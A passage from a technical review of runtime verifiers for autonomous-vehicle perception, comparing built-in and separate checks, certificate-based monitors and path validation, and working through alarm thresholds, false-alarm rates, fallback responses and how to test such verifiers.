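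A built-in verifier has the advantage that developers can train it together with the detector. LFA can use only the information in the frozen detector's features. Joint training can change those features, so the detector might keep more information about faint objects or stop missing them. But the detector and the verifier then learn from the same labels, so any gaps in those labels can affect both.

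Sharing computation saves time, but a separate verifier can get most of this saving by using the detector's features. LFA processes only averages, so it runs in less than a millisecond and has 1.8 million adjustable parameters, compared with 11.2 million in the network that earlier methods used to process complete feature maps.

A built-in check can also pass its uncertainty on to the planner. If the network marks a patch of road as uncertain, the planner can slow the car before it gets there. A separate verifier could send the same information, but a planner trained together with the network can learn how cautious to be at each level of uncertainty.

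### Reasons to keep it separate

A built-in check shares the network's sensor data, features, labels and usually its processor, so many of the same faults can make both fail. If the software freezes, the check freezes too, whereas a separate verifier could detect that new object lists have stopped arriving. Separate software does not by itself remove the other shared causes of failure, because a verifier like LFA still depends on the detector's camera data.

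Engineers can also analyse a small component more thoroughly than a large one. The LiDAR algorithm in Perception Simplex is simple enough for a proof, but a full-sized detector is not, and a check built into it has the same problem. According to *Synergistic Simplex*, safety standards bar a safety layer from relying on information from networks that engineers can't verify.

Network updates are another reason to prefer a separate verifier. In the paper on wheels and arms, Keser and colleagues warn that developers must adapt a monitor built for one network whenever that network changes, which can be costly and introduce errors. They say the same about networks trained to output their own trustworthiness. This argument also counts against the second stage of Keser's plan, which appeared the same year. A geometric LiDAR detector needs no such work when the network is updated, but LFA does, even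 though it is separate.

Keser and colleagues also describe the obvious alternative of comparing the detector with an independent model. It is hard to find one that runs in real time, works in varied conditions and doesn't complicate the safety assessment. Several newer designs split the check between a separate component and the network or planner.

### Letting the planner choose where to look

*Check Your Blind Spots* replaces the object list with a different trigger. Its method, DGSP, starts with a quick detection pass on a low-resolution image. It then places imaginary objects at different positions and tests whether each would change the planner's action. If *S* is the current list of objects and π(*S*) is the planner's action, the positions that matter are

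$$Z(S) = \{x : \pi(S \cup \{o_x\}) \neq \pi(S)\}$$

where *o<sub>x</sub>* is an imaginary object at *x*. On a clear road, this set might cover the lane ahead out to the distance at which the planner would start braking. A position behind the vehicle usually wouldn't belong to it.

DGSP runs a detector on high-resolution crops of those areas and on the reported objects that justify the current action. It repeats this process until the results no longer change the action. DGSP can find a missed pedestrian in the lane even if the first pass contains no trace of them, because it examines the area anyway.

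The paper proves that a planner that brakes according to the most urgent object, or one that chooses among fixed paths, takes the same final action as if the detector had processed the whole frame at high resolution. The proof assumes that the detector finds the same objects in a crop as in the whole frame, and that the crops cover every object that matters. Real images meet these assumptions only approximately. On three driving datasets, the actions agreed on 97.5% to 98.7% of frames, while DGSP processed 22% to 27% as many pixels as the whole frame contains. At ten frames a second, that is one disagreement every four to eight seconds on average. When the researchers made both assumptions hold artificially, agreement rose to at least 99.7%.

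The high-resolution detector also limits the method. If it misses the pedestrian too, DGSP reproduces the reference action perfectly and the vehicle still doesn't brake. But the set *Z*(*S*) doesn't depend on the sensor, so a developer could use this set to direct a LiDAR check instead.

### Which network outputs a safety layer may use

Perception Simplex keeps its safety layer almost completely separate, which makes it brake too often. Without lane data, it can treat a car parked beside the lane as an obstacle in its path. *Synergistic Simplex* adds two-way communication.

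The safety layer tells the planner about an obstacle the network missed and requests a new plan. The vehicle follows the new plan only if it passes the safety layer's check; otherwise, the safety layer brakes. The first theorem shows that the resulting action always meets the safety constraints if the check is sound and a safe action exists.

The other direction is riskier, because the safety layer uses the network's outputs. Whether it may use an output depends on how the function that produces it is connected to the network's obstacle detector:

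| Function | Example | May the safety layer use it? |
|---|---|---|
| Neither feeds the obstacle detector nor receives data from it | Lane detection | Yes |
| Feeds the obstacle detector | Preprocessing of sensor data | No, because one fault could mislead both layers |
| Receives data from the obstacle detector | Planning | Not covered, because it would create a loop that the proof excludes |

The proof for lane detection assumes that the detected lanes are correct. If they are, a missed obstacle still can't cause a failure that the original safety layer would have prevented. *Synergistic Simplex* compares this to assuming that the brakes work, since a vehicle with faulty lane detection is unsafe anyway.

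Another theorem covers the case in which lane detection and obstacle detection are both wrong. Let *a* be the probability that the lane error makes the vehicle act unsafely by itself, *b* the probability that the missed obstacle does so if nothing intervenes, and *c* the probability that the lane error also misleads the safety layer. The probabilities of failure are

$$p_{\text{separate}} = a \qquad p_{\text{with lanes}} = a + bc - abc \qquad p_{\text{network alone}} = a + b - ab$$

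If *a* = 0.2 and *b* = 0.9, the network alone fails with probability 0.92, and the original safety layer reduces this to 0.2. Using the lanes raises the failure probability only to about 0.24 if *c* = 0.05, which fits the paper's description of the extra risk as marginal, but to 0.56 if *c* = 0.5.

In the experiments, a single driving network, TransFuser++, produces both the lanes and the obstacles. The paper counts them as independent because neither output feeds the other. But the outputs of one network usually share its early layers, and a fault there could make the network miss a car and misplace the lane in the same frame. The fault would then reach the safety layer through the lane data, much as it would through the forbidden preprocessing output. The theorem remains true, but its assumption of correct lanes may fail when the vehicle most needs the safety layer. A developer could reduce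 this risk by taking the lanes from a separate network or a map.

The researchers tested the lane data in the driving simulator CARLA, with stationary obstacles, clear weather and no other traffic. They imitated missed objects by recording the network's actions on an empty road and replaying them with an obstacle present. The safety layer braked for obstacles in the vehicle's own lane, released the throttle for those in a neighbouring lane and ignored the rest.

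| Design | Collisions, obstacle in lane | Routes completed, obstacle in next lane |
|---|---|---|
| Network alone | 10 of 10 runs | 10 of 10 |
| Perception Simplex | 0 of 10 | 1 of 10 |
| Synergistic Simplex with lane data | 0 of 10 | 7 of 10 |

Neither safety layer completed a route when the obstacle was in the vehicle's lane, because each run ended when the vehicle stopped. The team tested replanning in another simulator, nuPlan, because TransFuser++ can't accept external constraints. The vehicle completed 29 of 39 runs there by changing lanes early enough.

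Lane data clearly reduced needless braking. But the researchers assumed the lanes were correct throughout, so they didn't test incorrect lanes, the situation in which this design loses protection. They also never tested both directions of communication in one vehicle.

### Making the controller prove that the road is clear

In *Certified Perception for Autonomous Cars*, Guajardo, Bryan and colleagues, mainly from MIT and the Toyota Research Institute, took a different approach. The driving software has to justify each action with what they call a certificate. The controller, which can use neural networks, interprets the scene and selects sensor readings that support its interpretation. A small monitor then checks those readings. The monitor doesn't search for objects, so it can be much simpler than a second detector.

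The certificate consists of LiDAR points with digital signatures, so that faulty software can't invent readings. The controller sorts the points into objects and road surface, gives each object a velocity, and lists pairs of points that link each object together. The monitor runs five tests:

1. Linked points in an object must be close together.
2. Their velocities must be similar.
3. Every cell of a grid covering the view ahead must contain at least one point.
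4. Points labelled as road must be at ground level.
5. Every object must be farther away than the vehicle's stopping distance, taking the object's own speed into account.

The first two tests stop the controller from merging a pedestrian with a nearby car. The fourth stops it from labelling an obstacle as road. The third matters most for missed objects because it stops the controller from leaving out part of the scene. An empty certificate fails at once, although an empty object list would pass every output-triggered check. Chow explains in *Certified Control in autonomous vehicles with visual lane finding and LiDAR* that the monitor brakes when it classifies the vehicle's state as unsafe.

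The certificate therefore has to show that the path is clear, but only at the grid's resolution. Suppose each cell is one degree wide, or about 0.7 metres at 40 metres. A pedestrian half a metre wide could stand in a column of cells that also contain points from a wall behind them. The controller could include the wall points, omit the pedestrian and still pass the third test. Smaller cells would make this harder, but more of them would be empty, causing more false alarms.

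Another weakness is that a dark or reflective object that returns no laser pulses could look like sky. The sky returns no pulses either, so the certificate represents it with points at infinite distance. The controller and the monitor could both miss the object because they rely on the same LiDAR, which makes this a common-cause failure.

Guajardo and colleagues list further limits. The monitor can't detect when the controller has split one object into several, and it doesn't allow for noise or missing points. It may also reject a real object seen at a steep angle, because neighbouring laser points on its surface can be far apart.

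The paper tests the method in the CARLA simulator on four kinds of scene, including a bicycle crossing the road as in the Tempe crash. In the bicycle scene, the controller had separated the objects correctly, and the monitor rejected the certificate because the bicycle was too close for the vehicle's speed. This shows that the distance test works, but not how often the monitor would catch a missed object. The paper gives no error rates.

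*Certified Control* (2021) describes the complete architecture and includes a formal verification of a LiDAR certificate. The verification covers the monitor's checking, so developers can update the network without repeating the verification, as long as the certificate keeps the same form. But they have to make the controller produce certificates, which is harder than attaching a monitor to a finished system.

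### Checking the plans of end-to-end networks

Some driving networks turn sensor data directly into a path or steering commands. Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* names Tesla, Wayve and Waabi as companies taking this end-to-end approach. Such a network can work without producing an object list, so an output-triggered verifier may have no objects to check.

Some end-to-end networks, such as TransFuser++, also output a list of objects, but this list may not match the information that determines the steering. A network might steer around a car that isn't on its list, or list a car and drive into it. A verifier can avoid this problem by checking the planned path against obstacles, if it has a reliable source of obstacle data.

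Waymo, which runs driverless taxis, uses a separate validation layer on the vehicle to verify the paths that its driving network generates. In December 2025, Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* described a large model whose parts exchange learned features and can train together end to end. The model also outputs objects, their attributes and a description of the road, which make it possible to check its work while driving.

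In August 2026, Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* described the layer in more detail. The layer is itself based on AI. It checks every proposed path against physical limits and traffic laws, and acts as a backstop if a path breaks a limit or risks a collision. Waymo calls the layer independent and considers it essential for driverless operation at scale.

Neither account states whether the layer detects obstacles itself. If it gets its object data from the main model, and that model misses a pedestrian 20 metres ahead, the layer could approve a straight path at 50 km/h because the path obeys the speed limit, stays in its lane and is easy to drive. The 2025 account adds that the main model produces signals for validating paths, which suggests that the layer depends on it at least partly, though it might also have other sources.

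Waymo also reports a more than tenfold reduction in crashes with serious injuries compared with human drivers. That figure covers the whole system, and Waymo hasn't published how many collisions the validation layer prevents or how often it wrongly rejects a path.

Srikanth Thirumalai, Waymo's vice president of onboard software, told Axios that purely end-to-end systems could not meet the company's safety requirements at its scale. His claim is informative because Waymo has tried such systems, but the company has published no comparison. As Axios points out, the standards Waymo recommends also favour a company with its long head start, and Waymo's experience doesn't settle the debate.

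### Matching the design to the vehicle

The best design depends mostly on which sensors the vehicle has and how much of the software the developer can change:

| Situation | Suitable design | Main remaining weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Ghosts are the main problem, and the developer can access only the object list | Output-triggered verifier | Can't find unreported objects and may delete real ones |
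| The vehicle has LiDAR, and the detector comes from a supplier | Separate geometric detector that runs on every sweep | Objects the LiDAR doesn't record, and fast oncoming traffic |
| That detector causes too much braking for objects beside the lane | Geometric detector with lane data from a separate network or a map | Lane errors that coincide with missed objects |
| The vehicle has only cameras, and the developer can read the detector's layers | Internal-signal verifier, retrained after each update | Objects that leave no trace in the features, and many false alarms |
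| The developer trains the detector and can measure misses before and after a change | Built-in check, plus a separate verifier with different evidence | Small or unmeasured gains from the built-in part |
| Processing every frame at high resolution takes too long | High-resolution checks where an unseen object would change the plan | Objects that the high-resolution detector also misses |
| The developer can redesign the controller and wants a monitor simple enough to verify | Certificate that accounts for the whole view ahead | Objects that fit between the selected points or return no echo |
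| An end-to-end network plans the path | Path check with obstacle data from outside the network | Misses shared by the network and the source of the obstacle data |

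## Setting the alarm threshold and the vehicle's response

An alarm prevents a collision only if the vehicle can still act on it. In the stopping-distance example, a vehicle at 50 km/h needs about 23 metres to stop. If the verifier reports a missed object 15 metres ahead, the vehicle will still hit it, but at about 35 km/h instead of 50.

Few studies have the alarm trigger the brakes. Xiong, Liu and colleagues (2025) tested this in a simulator in *Collision Risk Estimation via Loss Prediction in End-to-End Autonomous Driving*. Their monitor predicts whether a driving network's planned path will lead to a collision, and the vehicle brakes to a standstill at the first alarm. This cut the collision rate from 63.9% to 23.7%. With a stationary object ahead, the rate fell from 36.6% to 0.6%. With an oncoming vehicle, it fell only from 85.2% to 55.6%, probably because the stopped vehicle is still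 in the other's path.

*Dual Stress* (2026) describes a similar test in robot navigation, where braking fully as soon as the alarm went off avoided 82 of 85 simulated collisions. The researchers haven't yet tried the same braking at moments without an alarm, so they can't rule out that braking at almost any time would have avoided some of those collisions.

Both tests used dangerous situations, so a monitor that always raised an alarm would probably have done well too. Choosing a threshold is harder for ordinary driving, where most frames contain no dangerous miss.

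### Safety gained and availability lost

Dario, Chenevier and colleagues (2026), in *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning*, use three measures for this trade-off. Their application is aircraft landing, where a network has to find the runway in a camera image, but the measures suit a car equally well. For *n* images:

$$\text{safety gain} = \frac{N_{\text{wrong, alarm}}}{n} \qquad \text{residual hazard} = \frac{N_{\text{wrong, silent}}}{n} \qquad \text{availability cost} = \frac{N_{\text{right, alarm}}}{n}$$

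"Wrong" and "right" describe the network's output. Safety gain therefore counts correct alarms, residual hazard counts missed alarms, and availability cost counts false alarms. The first two add up to the network's error rate.

The runway detector was wrong on 20.2% of 2,212 test images. Dario and colleagues combined three monitors, which checked the aircraft's position, the appearance of the image and the network's internal activity. Together, the monitors caught about half the errors (a safety gain of 0.097, with a residual hazard of 0.105), but they also needlessly rejected 31% of all images (an availability cost of 0.311).

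Rejecting images at random would have achieved almost as much. The monitors rejected 40.8% of the images, and rejecting that many at random would give a safety gain of 0.202 × 0.408, or about 0.082. The monitor of internal activity, used by itself, rejected 10.6% of the images, and its safety gain of 0.040 was nearly twice what random rejection at that rate would give.

These figures treat each image separately, but a vehicle's response lasts much longer than one image. Guerin, Ferreira and colleagues (2022), in *Unifying Evaluation of Machine Learning Safety Monitors*, introduced the three measures and showed the effect of this difference in simulation. They simulated 53 drives in which a pedestrian steps out between parked cars, and added faults such as smoke or sun flare to the camera images. Their monitor checked image contrast and whether boxes were consistent between frames, and the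 car stopped at the first alarm.

| What the evaluator counts | Safety gain | Residual hazard | Availability cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detection errors in single frames | 0.187 | 0.060 | 0.065 |
| Accidents and driving time | 0.075 | 0.075 | 0.800 |

On individual frames, the monitor caught three-quarters of the errors, with false alarms on just 6.5% of frames. Over whole drives, it prevented only about four of eight accidents and cut driving time by 80%. A single false alarm ended a drive, and if the false alarms were spread evenly, the first would come after about 15 of a drive's 220 frames. This test is harsher than real driving, where a vehicle could set off again after a needless stop.

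### Why most alarms are false

Yatbaz and colleagues tested TRIM, the verifier that uses CenterPoint's internal activity to predict missed objects, on 6,019 frames of driving data, 918 of which contained a miss. At a threshold that catches 50% of the frames with a miss, TRIM also raises a false alarm on 23.9% of the other 5,101 frames. At a threshold that catches 95%, the false-alarm rate rises to 75.9%.

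| | 50% recall | 95% recall |
|---|---|---|
| Correct alarms | 459 | 872 |
| False alarms | 1,219 | 3,872 |
| Frames with an alarm | 1,678 (28%) | 4,744 (79%) |
| Share of alarms that are right | 27% | 18% |
| Safety gain | 0.076 | 0.145 |
| Residual hazard | 0.076 | 0.008 |
| Availability cost | 0.203 | 0.643 |

A verifier that raised an alarm on every frame would be right 15% of the time, so an alarm at 95% recall adds little information. The absence of an alarm is more useful at that setting, because only 46 of the 1,275 frames without an alarm (3.6%) contain a miss.

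Raising recall from 50% to 95% adds about 3,066 alarms, of which 413 (13.5%) are correct. Alarms raised on randomly picked frames would be correct more often.

The share of correct alarms also depends on how common misses are. If misses occur in a share *p* of frames, and the verifier has a recall of *r* and a false-alarm rate of *f*, the share of alarms that are right is

$$q = \frac{r\,p}{r\,p + f\,(1-p)}$$

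In TRIM's test, *p* is 15% because the label counts any missed road user in a corridor 50 metres long. If misses that require a reaction occurred in 1% of frames, and TRIM's recall stayed at 50% and its false-alarm rate at 23.9%, only 2% of its alarms would be correct. For half of them to be correct, the false-alarm rate would have to fall to about 0.5%.

*Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving* measures this effect in a test that counted only dangerous misses of a stopped car ahead, which occurred in about 0.5% of the images. The monitor with the highest safety gain, 0.0048, had an availability cost of 0.769, with 160 false alarms for every correct one. The paper's own monitor had an availability cost of only 0.032, but its safety gain was zero. These numbers are rough because the test contained only about a dozen dangerous misses.

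Emergency braking on TRIM's alarms alone would therefore be a mistake. The test frames cover 50 minutes of driving, so even at 50% recall, about 24 frames per minute contain false alarms. Many of these frames are consecutive, and each run of them would cause only one braking event, but the vehicle would still brake needlessly far too often, risking a rear-end collision each time.

Xiong and colleagues count a run of consecutive alarms as one event, which is closer to what passengers would experience. Even with one false alarm every two minutes, their better monitor missed about half the situations in which the planned path would have led to a collision. A product might need a rate closer to one false alarm per hour, which 50 minutes of recordings are too short to measure.

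More false alarms are acceptable when the vehicle's response is milder. If a vehicle slows from 50 to 40 km/h during every TRIM alarm at the 50% setting, its average speed falls only to about 47 km/h, while its stopping distance during those alarms falls from 23 to 16 metres. At the 95% setting the average is 42 km/h, so the alarm offers little advantage over driving at 40 km/h all the time.

Selecting data for engineers to review is easier still, since a false alarm only wastes the reviewer's time. The 1,678 frames flagged at 50% recall contain 459 misses, compared with about 256 in the same number of randomly chosen frames.

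A simple rule connects the threshold with the response. If a correct response prevents harm *B* and a needless one causes harm *C*, responding is worthwhile when

$$q\,B > (1-q)\,C$$

If *q* is 27%, a correct response must prevent at least 2.7 times as much harm as a needless one causes, and if *q* is 2%, about 47 times as much. When a developer considers lowering the threshold, *q* should be the share of the additional alarms that are right, which can be much lower than the share for all alarms.

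In *Drive the Thoughts*, Yu, Feng and Elbaum (2026) describe a monitor that checks whether a driving network's planned path matches its written reasoning. At the strictest threshold, 77% to 88% of the alarms were correct, but the monitor caught only 27% to 42% of the mismatches. They consider this setting suitable for a disruptive response such as a fallback manoeuvre. At a loose threshold, the monitor caught at least 88% of the mismatches, but most of its alarms were false, so this setting suits only a minor response such as logging the plan for review.

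### Filtering out false alarms

A safety zone removes alarms about objects that the vehicle can't hit. The zone has to include the distance the vehicle travels during the verifier's delay, which at 50 km/h is 1.4 metres for every 0.1 seconds. If the zone is too small, the verifier will suppress an alarm about a real obstacle until the vehicle is too close to stop.

Alarms can be filtered by zone only if they include a location. *Safe Perception* (2022) describes a LiDAR monitor that searches for missed objects and applies further filters to reduce false alarms. The few misses that remained in its evaluation involved heavily occluded objects that posed no direct risk to the vehicle. Training a verifier only on misses inside a zone, as with TRIM's corridor, makes correct alarms rarer, so the share of alarms that are correct can fall, as it did in the test with the stopped car.

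Persistence means waiting until several frames in a row trigger the alarm. If errors in successive frames are independent, requiring *K* triggers reduces a false-alarm rate of α to about α<sup>*K*</sup>, according to *Progress-Based Fault Detection and Health-Aware Task Allocation for Heterogeneous Multi-Robot Systems* (2026). The same reasoning applies to recall. For TRIM at the 50% setting, this would give:

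| Frames in a row | Recall | False-alarm rate | Share of alarms that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 23.9% | 27% |
| 2 | 25% | 5.7% | 44% |
| 3 | 12.5% | 1.4% | 62% |

In practice, successive frames are correlated. A crowded street that causes one false alarm will often cause another half a second later, so requiring alarms to persist will remove fewer false alarms than the table suggests. It will also remove fewer correct alarms, because many misses last for several frames.

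TRIM's test frames are half a second apart, so a vehicle moving at 50 km/h travels 6.9 metres while waiting for one more frame. In the earlier example of an object that becomes visible at 30 metres, that is all the distance the vehicle has to spare. At ten frames a second, the vehicle travels only 1.4 metres during the wait, but the two frames are also more alike.

Yu and colleagues measured a similar trade-off. When they required two alarms in a row, the share of alarms that were correct rose from 58% to 88%, while recall fell from 88% to 60%. *LSRE* (2025) uses hysteresis, which makes an alarm harder to switch on or off, so brief fluctuations have less effect. In 30 minutes of normal simulated driving, this reduced false alarms from 8.29% to 0.98% of frames. Those drives contained no dangerous events, so the test couldn't measure how many correct alarms hysteresis would delay or remove.

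Some of the alarms lost this way concern misses too short to matter. In the worked requirement, the detector is allowed to miss an object for up to five frames at ten frames a second. A verifier that waits for three frames can still raise an alarm within that limit, and it does not raise one for a miss of one or two frames.

A developer can also require two verifiers to agree. Suppose each catches 80% of misses and raises false alarms on 5% of the other frames, and their errors are independent:

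| Rule for raising an alarm | Recall | False-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|
| One verifier alone | 80% | 5% |
| Both verifiers must agree | 64% | 0.25% |
| Either verifier is enough | 96% | 9.75% |

Requiring both verifiers to agree removes most false alarms, but it also removes a fifth of the correct ones and makes the vehicle wait for the slower verifier. Dario and colleagues used the opposite rule, in which any monitor could reject an image, so each added monitor reduced availability. A vehicle can use both rules by slowing down when one verifier raises an alarm and braking harder when both do. If the alarms have locations, the vehicle should also check that they refer to the same place.

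### Matching the response to the alarm

The right response depends on how reliable the alarm is and whether it locates the object. These are the main options, from mildest to most severe:

| Response | Does the alarm need a location? | Suitable use | Cost of a false alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep a reported object but distrust it | Yes | Suspected ghost | Some needless caution |
| Add a provisional obstacle | Yes | Object found only by the verifier | A detour or needless braking |
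| Slow down | No | Possible miss somewhere ahead | Lost time |
| Request help | No | Lasting doubt about perception | An interruption for a driver or operator |
| Make a minimal risk manoeuvre | No | Confirmed failure that the vehicle can't drive with | A stopped vehicle that may block traffic |

If a doubtful object stays on the list, the planner can leave extra room around it and ease off the accelerator while it waits for more evidence. It should still brake in time if the doubt remains.

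A provisional obstacle is an area with no assigned object class that the planner must avoid. The vehicle removes it if later sensor data clearly show that the space is empty. The planner uses the vehicle's speed and path to decide how hard to brake. On a clear road at 50 km/h, it should slow gently for an obstacle 60 metres away and brake fully for one 20 metres away.

Slowing down suits alarms that don't give a location, such as TRIM's. It gives the detector more time to find the object, but it won't prevent a collision if the detector never finds it.

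Human help usually comes too late for an object directly ahead. If a driver takes five seconds to respond, a vehicle at 50 km/h travels 69 metres in that time. A request for help makes more sense when the problem will last, as in thick fog. *Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving* warns that a monitor with many false alarms leads to frequent takeover requests. According to *Automated vehicles* (2026), a remote operator also needs time to prepare mentally and technical support to recognise the failure.

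A minimal risk manoeuvre can itself be dangerous. *Teleoperation Operational Design Domain based on Minimal Risk Maneuver Capability* (2026) points out that stopping doesn't necessarily reduce the risk to an acceptable level, and that the vehicle has to take its surroundings into account. But the vehicle may have misperceived those surroundings. *Driving Through Uncertainty* (2025) notes that fallback plans which rely on perception remain vulnerable to sensor failures, and that emergency stops disrupt traffic. For example, if the camera network has missed a cyclist on the right, relying on the same network to pull over is dangerous. Stopping in the lane avoids the cyclist but may surprise the driver behind.

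The vehicle needs more than one fallback. *From Safety-Driven Redundancy to Value-Driven Architecture* (2026) argues that some faults allow a vehicle to keep driving with reduced abilities, while others leave it able only to stop. It cites work by Lee and colleagues showing that the timing of the manoeuvre and how the vehicle stops affect safety.

*Automated vehicles* describes cases in which a vehicle has stopped and a remote operator must choose between leaving it in an unacceptable place and moving it at an unacceptable risk. The paper suggests keeping automated vehicles off roads where they could not stop acceptably, even if they can drive there.

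The official terms are also changing. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) reports that a United Nations forum has adopted the first global rules for automated driving systems. GlobalAutoRegs (2026) lists a May 2026 draft amendment that would replace "minimal risk manoeuvre" with "fallback to a mitigated risk condition" in one table.

### When the verifier itself fails

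In *Formal Verification of an Approach for Systematic False Positive Mitigation*, Mehmed, Steiner and Čaušević analyse a common fail-silent design, which stops producing output when it detects a fault. A commander detects objects and plans a path. A simpler monitor processes sensor data separately and calculates the free space around the vehicle. A checker sends the path to the steering and brakes only if the path lies entirely within that free space. Otherwise the checker sends nothing, and a backup system takes over.

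If the monitor misses an obstacle, it overestimates the free space, and the checker may accept an unsafe path. The checker may also reject a safe path because the monitor overestimates an obstacle's size. Such false alarms are likely because the monitor is simpler and less precise than the commander. Mehmed and colleagues warn that frequent rejections make the system unavailable and can lead to rear-end collisions.

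As a remedy, they have the monitor send its free space to the commander, which then plans only in the area that both have found to be free. This area excludes every obstacle that either has found. The resulting path may be less comfortable, for instance because the vehicle has to change lanes, but the checker no longer has a reason to reject it.

The researchers modelled the design in a program that can prove properties of such systems. They considered these failures, covering the last by informal argument instead of proof:

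| What fails | What reaches the steering and brakes |
|---|---|
| The commander plans an unsafe path | Nothing, and the backup takes over |
| The commander plans an unintended but safe path | That path |
| The monitor's free space leaves no room to drive | Nothing, and the backup takes over |
| The monitor's free space is wrong but leaves room to drive | A different path from the intended one |
| The checker goes silent | Nothing, and the backup takes over |

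The checker provably never rejects a working commander's path unless the monitor is faulty, but the proof assumes that there is always a path that both a working commander and a working monitor allow. On a narrow street, the commander might measure a gap of 2.5 metres for a vehicle 2 metres wide. If the monitor adds a margin of 0.3 metres on each side, only 1.9 metres remain, and the vehicle stops even though both components are working.

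The analysis also allows only one part to fail at a time, so it doesn't cover common-cause failures. Mehmed and colleagues leave missed alarms to be handled by other measures, such as making the two parts different enough.

In this design, a checker that stops sending signals triggers the backup. A verifier that only sends alarms lacks this protection, because the planner can't distinguish a crashed verifier from one that has found no fault. A developer can fix this by making the verifier send a confirmation for each frame it has checked and treating a missing confirmation as an alarm.

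## Testing the verifier and making the safety case

Before a verifier is allowed to brake a vehicle, the developer has to show that it catches dangerous misses and seldom brakes unnecessarily. Testing usually starts with recorded drives and simulation and ends with the verifier running in real vehicles without controlling the brakes. Each of these tests can make a verifier look better than it is.

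### Recorded drives and missing labels

The developer replays labelled recordings through the detector and the verifier, then compares the verifier's alarms with the detector's misses. The developer should split the recordings by whole drives into separate sets for training, setting the threshold and final testing.

A developer who sets the threshold on the final part of the data will overestimate the verifier's performance. Suppose 20 versions of a verifier each catch 80% of misses in the long run, and the test contains 30 misses. If the versions' results are independent, there is about a 60% chance that at least one version catches 28 or more, an apparent recall of at least 93%. Similar versions tend to catch the same misses, which reduces the effect but doesn't remove it.

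Missing labels cause a different error, because a test counts a miss only if somebody labelled the object. Both people and detectors overlook small, dark and half-hidden objects. Suppose the recordings contain 10,000 objects in the safety zone, and the detector misses 100. The labellers overlook 200 objects, including 40 that the detector missed. The test then counts 60 misses among 9,800 objects, a miss rate of about 0.6% instead of 1%.

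The same gaps in the labels make a good verifier look worse than it is. Suppose it catches 50 of the 100 missed objects, including 20 that are unlabelled, and also raises 20 false alarms. Then 50 of its 70 alarms are correct (71%), but only 30 count as correct in the test (43%). If the developer tunes the verifier to remove the apparent false alarms, it will learn to ignore objects that both people and the detector overlook.

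Inspecting every alarm without a matching label corrects the second error but not the first. An object that the labellers, the detector and the verifier all missed produces no alarm to inspect. Labelling recordings backwards helps find such objects, because a pedestrian who is a few dark pixels at 60 metres is obvious at 15 metres, and a labeller can follow them back through the earlier frames.

A second labelling team makes it possible to estimate how many objects are still missing. If one team finds 950 objects, the other finds 940, and 900 appear in both sets, the estimated total is

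$$\frac{950 \times 940}{900} \approx 992$$

Together, the teams found 990 different objects, so about two would be missing. This estimate assumes that the teams overlook objects independently. An object that is hard to see is hard for both teams, so the real number of missing objects is probably higher.

### Injecting misses in simulation

*Strategy to Increase the Safety of a DNN-based Perception for HAD Systems* (Sämann, Schlicht and Hüger, 2020) distinguishes an error of the network, such as a missed object, from a failure of the whole vehicle, such as needless braking. Recordings are good for counting errors, but the recorded vehicle can't react to an alarm. Developers use fault injection to find out whether an alarm prevents a collision. They cause a fault on purpose and watch the response.

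The simplest injection deletes an object from the detector's list, as Bansal and colleagues did. The developer varies the speed, distance and duration of the miss, and records when the verifier raises an alarm and whether the vehicle stops. This tests the logic and timing well.

But a deleted object is often easier to find than one the detector really missed. Its response in the feature maps is intact, so a verifier that uses internal signals has a clear trace to detect. Its LiDAR echo is intact too, whereas in a real miss, the detector may have missed the object because it was half hidden and returned few points.

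The difference can be large. Suppose a verifier catches 99% of missed objects in plain view and 60% of half-hidden ones:

| Test | Share in plain view | Share half hidden | Recall of the verifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Injected misses | 90% | 10% | 95% |
| Real misses | 30% | 70% | 72% |

The verifier is the same in both rows. A developer can correct for this by weighting the injected cases to match a collection of real misses, provided the collection is large enough to be representative.

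Injecting the fault earlier, by degrading the sensor data until the detector itself misses the object, is more realistic. Sämann and colleagues list possible causes, including dirt and insects on the lens, data packets lost on the way to the network, and a sensor mounted at a different angle. If the verifier shares the sensor, it must receive the same degraded data. The developer should also freeze, delay and crash the verifier, because the system must not treat a lack of warnings from a failed verifier as evidence that no object was missed.

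These results depend on the simulator. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026) lists a June 2026 proposal to amend the UN rules for automated driving so that manufacturers must document the scope and limitations of each set of simulation tools. An important limitation for a verifier would be simulated fog that degrades the camera image but not the LiDAR echo, because the LiDAR check would then seem to work perfectly in fog.

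### Counting joint failures

A verifier's overall miss rate says little about how it performs when the detector has failed. Suppose a geometric LiDAR detector serves as the verifier, and both components process 20,000 labelled encounters:

| | Verifier finds the object | Verifier misses it |
|---|---|---|
| Detector finds the object | 18,880 | 920 |
| Detector misses it | 120 | 80 |

The verifier misses 1,000 of the 20,000 objects (5%), but it misses 80 of the 200 objects that the detector missed (40%). The second figure determines how much protection the verifier adds. Because it is based on only 200 objects, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 33% to 47%.

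Labels can also bias this measurement. To save work, many teams have a neural network propose labels and people correct them. If that network resembles the detector, the two will tend to overlook the same objects, and the table will omit some joint failures. The labels should come from other evidence, such as later frames or a survey-grade sensor that neither the detector nor the verifier uses.

Engineers should also record the cause of each joint failure. If eighty failures all had different causes, the verifier needs improvement, but if sixty of them happened in low sun, the vehicle may need another sensor or a rule against driving in those conditions.

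### Bad weather and unfamiliar places

According to Ferreira and colleagues, a monitor's ability to find errors can vary from one threat to another, so the developer has to test it on every threat that the safety analysis identifies. They separate threats by what is unusual about the input:

| Threat | Example | What it means for the test |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary error | A wrong output on data like the training data | Include familiar scenes as well as strange ones |
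| New kind of object | A dog, when the network has no class for dogs | Look for an alarm, because no class the network has is right |
| Degraded data | Fog, snow, darkness, a faulty camera | Vary the severity |
| Known object with an unusual look or setting | An overturned truck, or winter clothing after summer training | Find real examples, because removing noise won't help |

The developer should report results separately for each condition, because an average can hide poor performance in a rare one. If a verifier catches 90% of misses in clear weather and 30% in heavy rain, and 5% of the misses in the test occur in heavy rain, the average is 87%.

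The developer can test the system in an unfamiliar city by keeping all data from that city out of training and tuning. Repeated use spoils the test, because each fix adapts the system to that city. In a small example of this from Aslam and colleagues, an anomaly monitor flagged a person lying in the road, and the test vehicle stopped. After they retrained the perception network on that recording and repeated the scenario, the network recognised the person and the monitor raised no alarm. The result shows that the retraining loop works, but not how the network would handle a different person lying in a different street.

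### Running silently in real vehicles

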